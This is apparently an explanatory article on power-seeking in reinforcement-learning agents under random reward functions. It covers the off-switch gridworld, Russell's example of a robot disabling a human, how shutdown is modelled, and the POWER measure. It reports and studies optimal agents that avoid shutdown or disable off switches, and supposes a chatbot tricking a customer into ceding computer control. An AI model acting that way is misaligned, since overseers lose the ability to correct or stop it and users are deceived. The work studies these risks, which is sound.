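# Power-seeking in reinforcement-learning agents trained on randomly sampled reward functions

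## Background on reward, optimal behaviour and power

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, for what happens there. A rule called the reward function, which someone has to supply, assigns these numbers to situations. Since the late 2000s, writers on AI safety have argued that very capable agents would avoid shutdown, gather resources and keep their options open under most reward functions. In a small enough environment, one can check this claim by counting the reward functions that lead to such behaviour.

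A simple example is an agent that moves one cell at a time on a small grid. One cell holds an off switch, and an agent that steps onto it stays there for good. Each cell, including the switch, is assigned a random number, and these numbers form a reward function. The optimal behaviour for that reward function either ends on the switch or avoids it. Drawing new numbers a thousand times gives a thousand agents, and we can count how many avoid the switch. Nobody chose the reward functions to make agents survive, so a lopsided count must come from the layout of the grid or the method of drawing the numbers.

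Researchers call such a toy environment a gridworld. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built one with an off switch, a cell on the agent's route to a goal that has a 50% chance of trapping it until the episode ends. The agent can disable the switch by pressing a button, but this requires a longer walk. It receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. A direct walk of n steps therefore scores 50 − n half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −25 − n/2. A walk of m steps by way of the button scores 50 − m, which is better whenever m is below 75. So the highest-scoring behaviour is to disable the switch, although the designers want an agent that neither seeks interruptions nor avoids them.

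But Leike and colleagues wrote that reward function by hand. A designer can nearly always find a reward function that makes the button worth pressing, and can also find ones that make an agent hurry to the switch. Sampling reward functions at random takes that choice away from the designer.

### States, actions and value

The standard mathematical model here is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (in a gridworld, mostly the agent's position), a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached its current state. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state. A shutdown state is one where every action leads back to the same state.

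This worked example uses four cells in a row. From left to right, they are the switch, the start, a corridor and a far cell, with rewards of 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 1. At each step, the agent collects the reward of its current cell, then moves left, moves right or stays. Once on the switch, it can only stay.

To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and the discount rate, written γ (gamma), supplies it. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.9, an agent that walks right from the start and then stays in the far cell collects

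0.2 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 1) + (0.729 × 1) + … = 8.3

The sum is finite because a constant reward r, collected forever, adds up to r / (1 − γ). Stepping left onto the switch gives 0.2 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.6, so walking right is better. With the same reward function but γ at 0.5, stepping onto the switch is better, because it is worth 0.8 and walking right is worth 0.7. A short-sighted agent takes the moderate reward nearby, which in this example happens to be at the off switch.

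The value of a state under a policy is this discounted sum, averaged over chance events if there are any. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state. Every finite MDP with γ below 1 has at least one, and sometimes several tie. In the four-cell world the optimal values are these:

| Cell | Reward | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0.6 | 6 | 1.2 |
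| Start | 0.2 | 8.3 | 0.8 |
| Corridor | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Far cell | 1 | 10 | 2 |

The corridor pays nothing and is still worth more than the switch when γ is 0.9, because of where it leads.

### Computing a policy and learning one

There are two quite different ways to arrive at a policy. One is to calculate it from full knowledge of the environment, and the usual method is value iteration. It starts with a value of zero for every cell and then sweeps over the cells again and again, replacing each value by

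V(s) = R(s) + γ × (the highest V among the cells reachable from s)

where R(s) is the reward of cell s. (If moves have uncertain results, the highest average over possible next cells takes the place of the highest V.) In the four-cell world with γ at 0.9, the second sweep leaves the switch at 1.14 and the corridor at 0.9, so an agent that went by those numbers would turn left at the start. After the third sweep the corridor leads by 1.71 to 1.63, and it stays ahead while the values climb towards 9 and 6. The calculation involves no experience at all. The agent never takes a step until the answer is ready.

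The other way is trial and error. The agent starts without knowing the transition function or the rewards, and adjusts its behaviour according to the results of its actions. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate for each action in each state. After every move, it shifts the relevant estimate a little towards the reward it received plus γ times its best estimate for the new state. If all estimates start at zero and the agent happens to try the switch first, the estimate for "left" rises above zero while the estimate for "right" does not. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will then go left in every later episode and never find the far cell. Occasional random moves solve this problem in a row of four cells. In larger worlds, exploration takes much longer, and there are too many states to give each its own table entry. Backgammon, for example, has about 10²⁰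 states. Practical systems replace the table with a neural network, which must estimate values for states the agent has never visited.

The learning rule can matter as well as the amount of exploration, so two agents with the same reward function in the same world can respond differently to interruption. Leike and colleagues report a 2016 result by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong about interruptions that override the agent's action rather than pin the agent to a cell. Q-learning is indifferent to these interruptions, but Sarsa is not. Sarsa is a closely related algorithm that learns from the actions the agent goes on to take, and a simple modification sometimes makes it indifferent too.

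### The instrumental convergence thesis

The idea that very different goals call for the same means predates the gridworld counts. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. By drives he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His stock example, described briefly in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so nearly any action that keeps it running serves its goal better than one that lets someone unplug it. Resources such as space, time, matter and free energy are useful for almost every goal, including playing chess.

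Omohundro also argued for treating advanced systems as maximisers. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles, and others can exploit it. A system able to modify itself would have reason to remove such flaws, and would eventually become an agent that maximises expected utility. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes expected-utility maximisation for his own results but doubts that optimisation pressure must produce it.

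The term "instrumental convergence" and the usual wording of the thesis come from Bostrom (2012), *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent's goal more likely to be realised, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's first example is self-preservation. If an agent's goal extends into the future, the agent can usually do something to further it by surviving, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Bostrom paired this with an orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, and gave the example of people who file tax returns to stay out of trouble, which nobody would call a drive.

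Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador disagreed in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They argued that natural selection gave animals survival instincts, whereas AI systems did not evolve, so their intelligence does not come with an urge to survive and can serve whatever goals people set. They thought that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, which happened to go together in our primate ancestors. This reply largely misses Bostrom's argument, which does not depend on any instinct, and Bostrom had himself warned against reading human motives into machines.

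*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records an online exchange in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a toy MDP. The agent gets reward only for fetching coffee, a human has some small probability of switching it off, and a button disables the human. The optimal policy presses the button, even though the model includes no emotion or instinct.

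LeCun had better replies than the one about evolution. He wrote that designers would have to be foolish to leave safeguard terms out of the objective, and that they could change the objective when problems surfaced. Russell answered that companies already build powerful systems around the wrong objective, citing Facebook's earlier pursuit of clicks. Zador asked how often disabling the human would be the best plan, given that humans might retaliate and there are other ways to protect the switch. He guessed that it would be optimal in almost no scenarios.

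Russell is right about his MDP, but it is a single reward function in a single environment, built to make the point, so it cannot show that the behaviour is common. Zador's objection is about how common the behaviour is, and neither side had a way to measure that.

### Why vary the reward and hold the environment fixed

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, supplied one. They start from what they call a rewardless MDP: states, actions and transitions, with the reward function left blank. One can then fill in the blank many times over and ask for what share of the reward functions a given action is optimal. They call that share the action's optimality probability. (Their measure of how much a state lets an agent achieve, POWER, also averages over reward functions.)

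Varying the reward function while keeping the environment fixed works like a controlled experiment. Bostrom's thesis predicts that the same means will serve a wide range of final goals. If one action is optimal for most of the reward functions, the structure of the environment must explain the pattern, because no particular goal does. If the reward functions split evenly between the actions, the thesis fails in that environment. Human-like instincts cannot affect the result because the model does not include them.

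Tarsney paraphrases the claim that a means is convergent as the claim that an instrumentally rational agent with randomly generated final goals would more likely than not pursue it. The randomness represents our ignorance of the agent's goals. The designers LeCun describes, however, choose objectives on purpose and add safeguards, and a count over random reward functions does not measure how often they would succeed. Bostrom's thesis also covers a wide range of situations, whereas a count in one grid covers only one and has to be repeated elsewhere. Tarsney also notes that a discounted sum of step-by-step rewards is already a fairly specific kind of goal.

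### Optimal policy, trained policy and attributed goal

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that certain things would help realise a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. The second does not automatically follow from the first. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

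By definition, an optimal policy maximises expected discounted reward. Any scruples would already be included in the reward function, so if avoiding the switch yields a higher value, every optimal policy avoids it. Optimal policies are convenient to prove theorems about because they are defined by a reward function, an environment and a discount rate, whether or not anyone builds an agent.

A trained policy is the policy a learning algorithm produces. It depends on everything the optimal policy depends on, as well as the algorithm, how the agent explored and which states it visited in training, and it may be far from optimal. Turner and colleagues model highly intelligent agents as optimal policies and leave learned policies to future work.

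An attributed goal is different because it is an observer's description. Someone sees a trained agent walk right from the start cell every time and concludes that it is "trying to reach the far cell" or "avoiding the switch". In the four-cell world with γ at 0.9, that walk is optimal under the original reward function and also under a version in which the switch pays 0.1 instead of 0.6. If the corridor is walled off, the agent does best under the original rewards by moving onto the switch, which is worth 5.6, compared with 2 for staying at the start. Under the altered rewards, it does best by staying, because moving onto the switch is worth only 1.1. The observer could not have predicted which of these to expect from walks to the right, however many they had seen.

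*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that starts from this ambiguity. They assume that an agent learns to optimise some reward function in training, not necessarily the true one, and that every reward function that would have produced optimal behaviour in training is equally likely to be the one learned. The argument depends on both assumptions. In the 2019 exchange, LeCun had already questioned something close to the first when he said that AI systems are trained in advance to optimise an objective and then carry out their task without regard to it. On that view, training can produce a policy that contains no reward function, and the goal exists only in the observer's account.

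## How random reward functions are drawn, and how shutdown is represented

Counting optimal policies over random reward functions requires a rule for drawing the functions, and different rules can give very different counts in the same world. The count also depends on how much reward the agent gets after shutdown, and the theorems handle that reward differently from ordinary training software.

### Ways of drawing a reward function

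The simplest rule draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues describe this as the maximum-entropy distribution, meaning that it assumes as little as possible about where the reward lies. They have in mind someone who knows which environment a system will work in but not its exact reward function, since engineers often add terms that speed up learning or encourage exploration. They also have in mind someone who wants to reason about future agents whose details nobody knows yet.

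This way of drawing rewards does not itself favour any direction. An agent with γ = 0 maximises only the reward of the next state, and each neighbouring state is equally likely to have the highest reward. So if most far-sighted agents go right, the cause lies in the states beyond the next one.

In practice, people reward a few measured features rather than drawing a separate reward for each state. Under independent draws, two camera images that differ by one pixel get unrelated rewards, and a backgammon program would need about 10²⁰ separate numbers. Thorstad recounts two cases in which the designers rewarded the wrong measurement. One agent was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red brick's top, so it learned to stand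 the red brick on end. Independent draws would almost never produce even reward functions like these.

Uniform draws can still be used to measure how an agent's actions change what it is able to achieve. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Alex Turner described an agent that has an ordinary goal and pays a penalty for changing its ability to achieve other goals. In the first experiments, those other goals were uniformly random reward functions. In one test, the agent could either shove a box irreversibly into a corner or take a slightly longer path around it. The random functions stand in for whatever else someone might want from the environment, even if nobody wants any of those particular goals.

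Another option is to pick one state at random, give it a reward of 1 and give every other state 0. This fits tasks like reaching a charging station and staying there. The agent never settles for a moderate reward nearby, because no other state gives any reward. In the four-cell world, at any γ above 0, the agent goes to the switch only when the switch is the rewarded cell, which happens in one draw out of four. With independent uniform rewards, the share of agents that go to the switch is also one in four when γ is near 1, but it rises to one in three when γ is near 0, because the far cell's reward is then discounted to almost nothing.

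Most hand-written rewards are closer to a weighted sum,

R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …

where each f measures some feature of the state and only the weights w are random. In a video game such as Montezuma's Revenge, the features could be the items the agent holds. The choice of features can overturn a count. Suppose an agent can either die or settle in any of 1,000 living states. With an independent draw for every state, death has the highest reward one time in 1,001, so a far-sighted agent avoids it for 99.9% of reward functions. If the only features are "dead" and "alive", each with its own random weight, the share falls to 50%.

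Features can also have the opposite effect. Suppose three rooms on the left all hold coal, while three rooms on the right hold coal, iron and gold. If each room's reward is drawn independently, each side is better half the time. If each material's weight is drawn independently instead, the right is strictly better two times out of three, and the two sides tie otherwise.

With two agents, such as a human and an AI system, one can draw two reward functions and control how similar they are. One method draws the human's reward for each state, then copies it to the AI system with probability p and draws a new number otherwise. The correlation between the two rewards is then p, so the goals coincide when p is 1 and are unrelated when p is 0. Giving the AI system 1 minus the human's reward makes them exact opponents. A single correlation spreads the disagreement evenly over all states, so it cannot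 represent the case where a designer and a system might agree about nearly everything except the off switch.

One could also favour simple reward functions, since people are more likely to write them. A common method weights each function by the length of the shortest program that computes it, halving the weight for every extra bit. This weighting can't fall entirely on functions that favour shutdown. If a program gives the shutdown state the highest reward, a slightly longer program can compute the same rewards and then swap the shutdown state's reward with another state's. But the guarantee is very weak, because if the swap takes 20 extra bits, the swapped version is only guaranteed about a millionth of the original's weight.

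### Rewards on states, actions and histories

So far the reward has depended only on the agent's current state. If it instead depends on the action, or on everything that has happened, the count can change even though the environment stays the same.

In an invented example, a device has two buttons. The agent's first press turns the screen on or off for good, and then the agent presses a button three more times. If the screen is on, one button makes it red and the other green. If the screen is off, it stays dark whatever the agent presses. Each reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

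If the reward depends only on the current screen, the agent's best plan is to show the highest-reward screen three times. Switching off is optimal only if the dark screen has the highest of the three draws, so staying on is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. If every sequence of screens gets its own draw, staying on allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sequences and switching off allows one, so switching off is optimal for one in nine reward functions. With 20 presses instead of three, it would be optimal for fewer than one in a million.

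Adding the button presses to the history removes this pull completely. The agent can still press the buttons in eight different sequences in front of a dark screen, and each sequence now has its own randomly drawn reward, so both choices lead to eight histories.

| What gets its own draw | Choices if off | Choices if on | Share favouring on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each screen | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Each pair of button and resulting screen | 2 | 2 | 50% |
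| Each sequence of screens | 1 | 8 | 89% |
| Each sequence of buttons and screens | 8 | 8 | 50% |

An agent rewarded only for which buttons it presses can always earn the same reward whether or not it switches the screen off, because it can press the same buttons either way.

In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner quotes a critic who objects to the whole approach on the grounds that its results depend on arbitrary modelling decisions. In the critic's example, a student records every action in a blog that no one reads, and a modeller includes the blog in the state. Different sequences of actions then never lead to the same state, so the map of possible futures becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and every state gives the agent equal power.

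Turner replies that the modeller doesn't choose what the states are, because they are determined by the task's dynamics and by how the system encodes its observations and actions. Most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost in Pac-Man because dying leaves the player stuck on one game-over screen. If the encoding distinguished "5 googolplex" versions of that screen, most reward functions would favour dying at once, but Turner says the claim that it does so is falsifiable and false.

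That answer works for Pac-Man, but some systems do keep a log. A sales chatbot's state, for example, might be the full text of the conversation, including anything the chatbot writes after the customer closes the window. Every message then leads to a new state with as many continuations as before. Drawing rewards independently for each transcript therefore doesn't favour any message, even one that would trick the customer into handing over control of a computer.

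Keeping a transcript doesn't make a dangerous system harmless. Suppose the state of the button device includes a log of all presses. If the rewards depend only on the screen, 67% of them still favour staying on. The share drops to 50% only if a reward is drawn independently for every combination of screen and log. The device behaves identically in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the distribution of rewards. Independent draws over transcripts are the less realistic choice for a chatbot, because a company would presumably reward it for sales, which depend on very little of the transcript.

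In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow selects an agent's intrinsic desires at random and finds that rational choice still has biases, including one towards preserving those desires and one towards options that leave less to chance. To illustrate the second bias, suppose an agent chooses between two certain outcomes and a coin flip between two others, with the value of each of the four drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The coin flip is worth the average of two draws, which is seldom very high. If that average is m, both certain outcomes fall below it with probability m². The mean of m² is 1/4 + 1/24, so the coin flip is the best option 29% of the time instead of a third.

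### Shutdown as an endless state or as the end of an episode

In Turner and colleagues' model, a shutdown state loops forever, and the agent keeps receiving the reward sampled for that state. For some reward functions, this makes shutdown the best state to be in. The switch in the four-cell world worked this way.

Training software usually ends the episode instead, so the environment resets and no more reward arrives. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual mathematical interpretation, in which the agent enters a state it can't leave (an "absorbing" state) and receives zero reward from then on. When a move ends the episode, Q-learning updates its estimate of that move's value towards the immediate reward alone, without adding any value for a next state.

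Suppose the switch in the four-cell world gives its reward of 0.6 once and then ends the episode. With γ = 0.5, stepping onto the switch was worth 0.8 when the reward repeated forever, which beat the 0.7 for walking right. Stepping onto it is now worth 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, so the agent walks right.

The sign of the rewards also matters if shutdown ends the episode. When shutdown lasts for ever, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers every value by 1 / (1 − γ) and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. When shutdown ends the episode, the same subtraction can change the optimal policy. With γ at 0.9 and the original rewards, walking right is worth 8.3 and heading for the switch is worth 0.74. After the subtraction, the switch gives −0.8 + 0.9 × (−0.4) = −1.16 and walking right gives −0.8 − 0.9 + 0 = −1.7, so the agent now heads for the switch.

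Whether shutdown ends the episode can also matter in a hand-written environment. In the off-switch gridworld of Leike and colleagues, an interrupted agent stays in its cell and loses 1 per step, down to a total of −100. If interruption ended the episode after k steps, the agent would lose just k, so only a much shorter detour to disable the switch would be worthwhile.

### An illustration with three lasting states

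In this illustrative example, which is not a published result, a far-sighted agent can settle in the best of three lasting states or enter shutdown. Rewards are drawn independently and uniformly. The rewards along the way hardly matter, because the total from a lasting reward outgrows any fixed sum as γ approaches 1.

If shutdown is permanent and has its own randomly drawn reward, the agent compares four rewards from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to be the highest, so 75% of reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. The range of the rewards does not affect this percentage.

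If shutdown ends the episode, the agent compares the highest of three rewards with zero. When rewards range from 0 to 1, the highest is always above zero, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for every reward function. When they range from −1 to 0, it is optimal for none. When they range from −1 to 1, shutdown is optimal only if all three rewards are negative, which has a probability of ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for the other 87.5% of reward functions.

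| Treatment of shutdown | Range of rewards | Share avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Endless, with its own draw | Any | 75% |
| Ends the episode at zero | 0 to 1 | 100% |
| Ends the episode at zero | −1 to 0 | 0% |
| Ends the episode at zero | −1 to 1 | 87.5% |

The 100% and 0% figures do not depend on the number of lasting states. With ten lasting states, the 75% figure would rise to 10/11, or 91%, and the 87.5% figure would rise to 99.9%.

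A designer could also fix the shutdown reward at some value c instead of drawing it. If the other three rewards are uniform on 0 to 1, shutdown has the highest reward with probability c³, since all three must fall below c. At c = 0.9, avoiding shutdown is better under only 27% of reward functions.

### The same bias in trained agents

The effect of the reward's sign shows up in imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert. In the adversarial version, a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward the higher D is. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) compared common formulas for that reward. One formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so it rewards the agent for every extra step it survives, while another, log D, is always negative and pushes the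 agent to finish early.

An experiment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, demonstrated the survival bonus. The discriminator had learned nothing and returned 0.5 for every move, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and no information about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent that copied the expert's moves directly. The reward function did not reward hopping itself, but the agent earned more the longer it kept the episode going.

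The same bonus is harmful when the task is to finish quickly. In a small example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert takes two moves to reach a goal, and the imitator can loop back once before finishing. With γ at 0.99 and no reward for the move back, the direct route is better only if the reward for the first move is less than about 2% of the reward for the last. With a fully trained discriminator it is about 63%, so looping earns a higher return. In a harder test, a robot arm had to reach a block in as few frames as possible, and the agent failed completely even with 600 demonstrations.

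*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) derives the survival bias even for a perfect discriminator, which gives a fixed reward for every expert action and nothing for any other, so a badly trained discriminator isn't the cause. Allowing both positive and negative rewards isn't enough either. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that a third formula, which allows both, tends to be negative early in training because the discriminator can easily distinguish a beginner from the expert. Agents then often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

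To fix this, they added an explicit absorbing state and learned a reward for it, so that the end of the episode contributes γ / (1 − γ) times that reward instead of zero. This state is like the endless shutdown state in the theorems, except that its reward is learned rather than random. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that the method is inconvenient in practice, because it turns a task of limited length into an endless one and the software has to add extra terminal states to each environment.

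Episodes also end when time runs out, and treating this like shutdown creates another distortion. Pardo and colleagues describe a world with two states, where the agent can wait for zero reward or jump into a trap. Jumping gives a reward of 1, but the agent then receives −1 at every step and can't escape. For a far-sighted agent with unlimited time, jumping is a mistake. If the episode ends after a fixed number of steps, the best policy is to jump at the last step, because the episode ends before the penalties begin. Their Hopper agent behaved similarly when it was given the remaining time, throwing itself forward at the end to gain distance and then falling.

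When the task is meant to continue, they recommend adding the estimated value of the last state if a time limit ends the episode, and leaving it out only if the environment ends it. A Hopper agent trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements from this change, especially on the simulated walking tasks Ant and HalfCheetah, and notes that researchers often overlook how time limits are handled or fail to document it. Anyone who trains agents on random rewards with standard software could therefore measure a strong tendency to avoid or seek shutdown that comes entirely from the range of the rewards and an unreported default for handling time limits.

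## How power and the keeping of options are measured

We can use a random sample of reward functions to measure a state's power, meaning how good a position it is for an agent whose goal could be anything. We can also count how many of the agents trained on those reward functions take a given action, such as walking onto the off switch. The two measurements often agree, but an action that leads to more power is sometimes the wrong move for most agents.

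### POWER

Turner and colleagues start from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Edouard Harris, who later ran experiments with their definition, illustrates it with a person who will one day have a goal but doesn't yet know what it will be. That person benefits from collecting money, contacts and useful knowledge, which would help them become either a janitor or president. In an MDP, the optimal value of a state measures how well an agent starting there can do under one reward function. Averaging that value over many reward functions therefore gives a natural first measure of power.

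This average has two faults. It includes the reward of the starting state itself, over which the agent has no control, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The definition of POWER corrects both:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the optimal value of state s under the reward function R. The agent knows R before it acts, so each reward function has its own optimal policy, and the averaging over reward functions comes last.

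Subtracting R(s) leaves the rewards from the next step onwards, which have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ changes these weights to 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on, which add up to 1. The result is a weighted average of the agent's future rewards, on the same scale as the rewards. In the four-cell world with γ at 0.9 and the original rewards, the start has a value of 8.3 and a reward of 0.2, which gives (8.3 − 0.2) × 0.1/0.9 = 0.9. The switch gives (6 − 0.6) × 0.1/0.9 = 0.6. POWER is the average of these results over the distribution of reward functions.

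Turner and colleagues calculate POWER by hand for three states, with every reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In a shutdown state, the agent collects the same reward forever, so the POWER is 1/2, the average of a single uniform draw. In another state, the agent can either stay or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. It picks the better of two draws, and since the highest of n uniform draws averages n/(n + 1), the POWER is 2/3.

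The remaining state also has a neighbour, but the agent can't stay in the neighbour and has to come straight back. Call the state's own reward a and the neighbour's b. If a is higher, the agent stays and collects a at every step. If b is higher, it alternates and collects b, a, b, a and so on. Either way it gets the better of the two rewards at odd steps, which averages 2/3, and a at even steps, which averages 1/2. Adding these up with the weights above gives

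POWER = (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ)

This value is close to 2/3 for a very short-sighted agent, is 0.59 at γ = 0.9, and tends to 7/12 (about 0.58) as γ approaches 1. It always lies between the values for the other two states.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves that when each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, POWER is at least the average reward and at most the average of the highest reward among all states. So if rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2 rather than zero. Each extra option adds less POWER than the one before. For a far-sighted agent, a second state it can stay in raises POWER from 0.5 to 0.67, while a tenth raises it only from 0.90 to 0.91.

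POWER also depends on how far away the agent's choices are. If the agent must pass through k states with no choices before it reaches a state with POWER P, its current POWER is (1 − γᵏ)/2 + γᵏP. For example, if k = 3 and P = 2/3, its current POWER is 0.62 at γ = 0.9 and 0.52 at γ = 0.5.

For Turner and colleagues, one action seeks more POWER than another if the next state it leads to has higher POWER, averaged over chance events. The ranking can depend on γ. When γ is near 0, POWER depends only on how many states the agent can reach in one further step, and when γ is near 1, it depends only on what the agent can keep up forever. The ranking also depends on the reward distribution. In the extreme case where all the reward is always on the shutdown state, that state has the highest POWER.

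### Estimating POWER by sampling

Calculating power exactly requires dividing the space of reward functions into regions, one for each plan that can be optimal, and integrating over every region. This is feasible in tiny worlds and some tree-like ones. Otherwise it is easier to estimate power by drawing a reward function, finding V\* by value iteration, computing (1 − γ)/γ × [V\*(s) − R(s)], and averaging the results over repeated draws. Harris did this with independent uniform rewards, and his company Gladstone AI has released an open-source toolchain, POWERplay, for the same purpose.

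How many draws are enough? Turner applies a standard bound on averages of independent samples, Hoeffding's inequality. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the chance that an estimate from n draws is off by ε or more is at most

2 × e^(−2nε²)

For an error under 0.05 with 95% confidence, the bound on the probability of a larger error must be at most 0.05 when ε = 0.05. The number of draws, n, must therefore be at least ln(40)/0.005 = 737.8, which rounds up to 738. An error under 0.01 with the same confidence takes 18,445 draws. Doubling the range of the rewards quadruples the number of draws needed for the same absolute error.

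The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, so a larger world doesn't need more draws, though each draw takes longer to solve. One run of value iteration gives the values of all states, so the same 738 reward functions can be used for a whole map, but the 95% confidence then applies to each state separately. For 95% confidence in 100 states together, 1,659 draws are enough. These are worst-case guarantees, and the typical error is much smaller. For the state with two lasting options and a POWER of 2/3, an estimate from 738 draws will usually be within 0.02 of the true value.

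### Optimality probability

POWER describes a position, so Turner and colleagues use a second measure, optimality probability, to describe behaviour. It is the share of reward functions for which an action is optimal in a given state. An action counts as optimal if at least one optimal policy takes it in that state, so tied actions all count and the shares can add up to more than 100%. Turner and colleagues define the same quantity for whole paths, such as "go to the switch and stay there". It can be estimated with the same sampling procedure, by recording a yes or no for each reward function instead of a value. With 738 draws, the error is again under 0.05 with 95% confidence, this time regardless of the range of the rewards.

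Turner and colleagues show by example that optimal agents do not always tend to choose the action with more POWER. In their example, an agent can go north or northeast. The northern state gives access to three lasting states, and the northeastern state to two of those three. With uniformly distributed rewards and as γ approaches 1, the northern state has a POWER of 3/4 and the northeastern state 2/3, but going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

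The following layout reproduces these numbers. The agent can stay in the northern state forever or move on from there to the northeastern state, which leads to two lasting states, A and B. For a third of reward functions, the northern state has a higher reward than A and B, so the agent should go north and stay. For the other two thirds, A or B has the highest reward, so the agent should go northeast directly. Going north first would delay its arrival by one step and earn it a lower reward during that step.

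The detour barely affects POWER, because one lost step makes almost no difference to a far-sighted agent's long-run average reward. When A or B is best, both positions are worth 3/4 on average. When the northern state is best, being there is worth 3/4 on average, while the better of A and B averages only 1/2. Northeast therefore has a POWER of 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Northeast is the better position twice as often as north, but only by a margin close to zero, while north is better by a quarter of the reward range on average when it is the better position. Averaging the values takes the size of these margins into account, unlike counting how often each position is better. Turner and colleagues compare this difference to that between a mean and a median.

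The disagreement also occurs when γ is far from 1. In another small environment, with γ at 0.12 and a reward distribution that favours high values, Turner calculates that the branch with less POWER has about a 0.91 probability of being optimal. A claim that "most agents seek power" therefore needs an argument about the environment, which the theorems supply for certain layouts.

### Agents that cannot find the best policy

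POWER as defined so far assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every reward function. By this definition, an ordinary lottery ticket buyer has the power to win, because some possible policy buys the winning ticket. Nobody would describe the buyer that way, so Turner and colleagues offer a second version, which replaces the optimal policy with the one the agent would actually use for a given reward function and discount rate. They describe this informally as the best policy the agent knows about.

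One example has 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions. At the start, half of them lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one lasting state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third lasting state, another leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that explores by trying actions at random will soon find the first, second and fifth lasting states, but it has practically no chance of finding the third or fourth, because each needs one particular action.

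The agent's POWER at the start, with uniform rewards and γ at 1, grows as it learns:

| What the agent knows | Lasting states it can choose from | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | No real choice | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3 | 3/4 |
| Everything | 5 | 5/6 |

The random agent gets 1/2 because its behaviour doesn't depend on the reward function, so on average it collects an average reward. The direction that offers more power also changes. An agent with full knowledge has more options on the right, where it can pick the best of three states (3/4) instead of the best of two (2/3). An agent that doesn't know the rare actions can reach only one lasting state on the right (1/2), so it seeks power by going left. This version suits trained agents better, but it takes a lot of work to measure, because one has to know what the learner would do under each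 sampled reward function, not only the one it was trained on.

A reader of Harris's post raised a harder objection to averaging at all. Most people would call a superhuman paperclip maker powerful even if it were useless for any other goal. But if it makes paperclips whatever the reward function is, it would score 1/2 under independent uniform rewards, the same as the random agent or an agent that someone has switched off. POWER measures how many different goals an agent could serve from a given position, so it does not measure how much a very capable system with one fixed goal can change the world.

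The same reader pointed out that giving up options can be an advantage. If a buyer and a seller would both accept any price between $5,000 and $10,000 for a used car, the buyer gains by publicly committing to pay no more than $5,000. Harris replied that the balance between losing one's own options and restricting someone else's depends on the situation. In a single-agent MDP, the transition function would have to include the seller's reaction.

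### Empowerment

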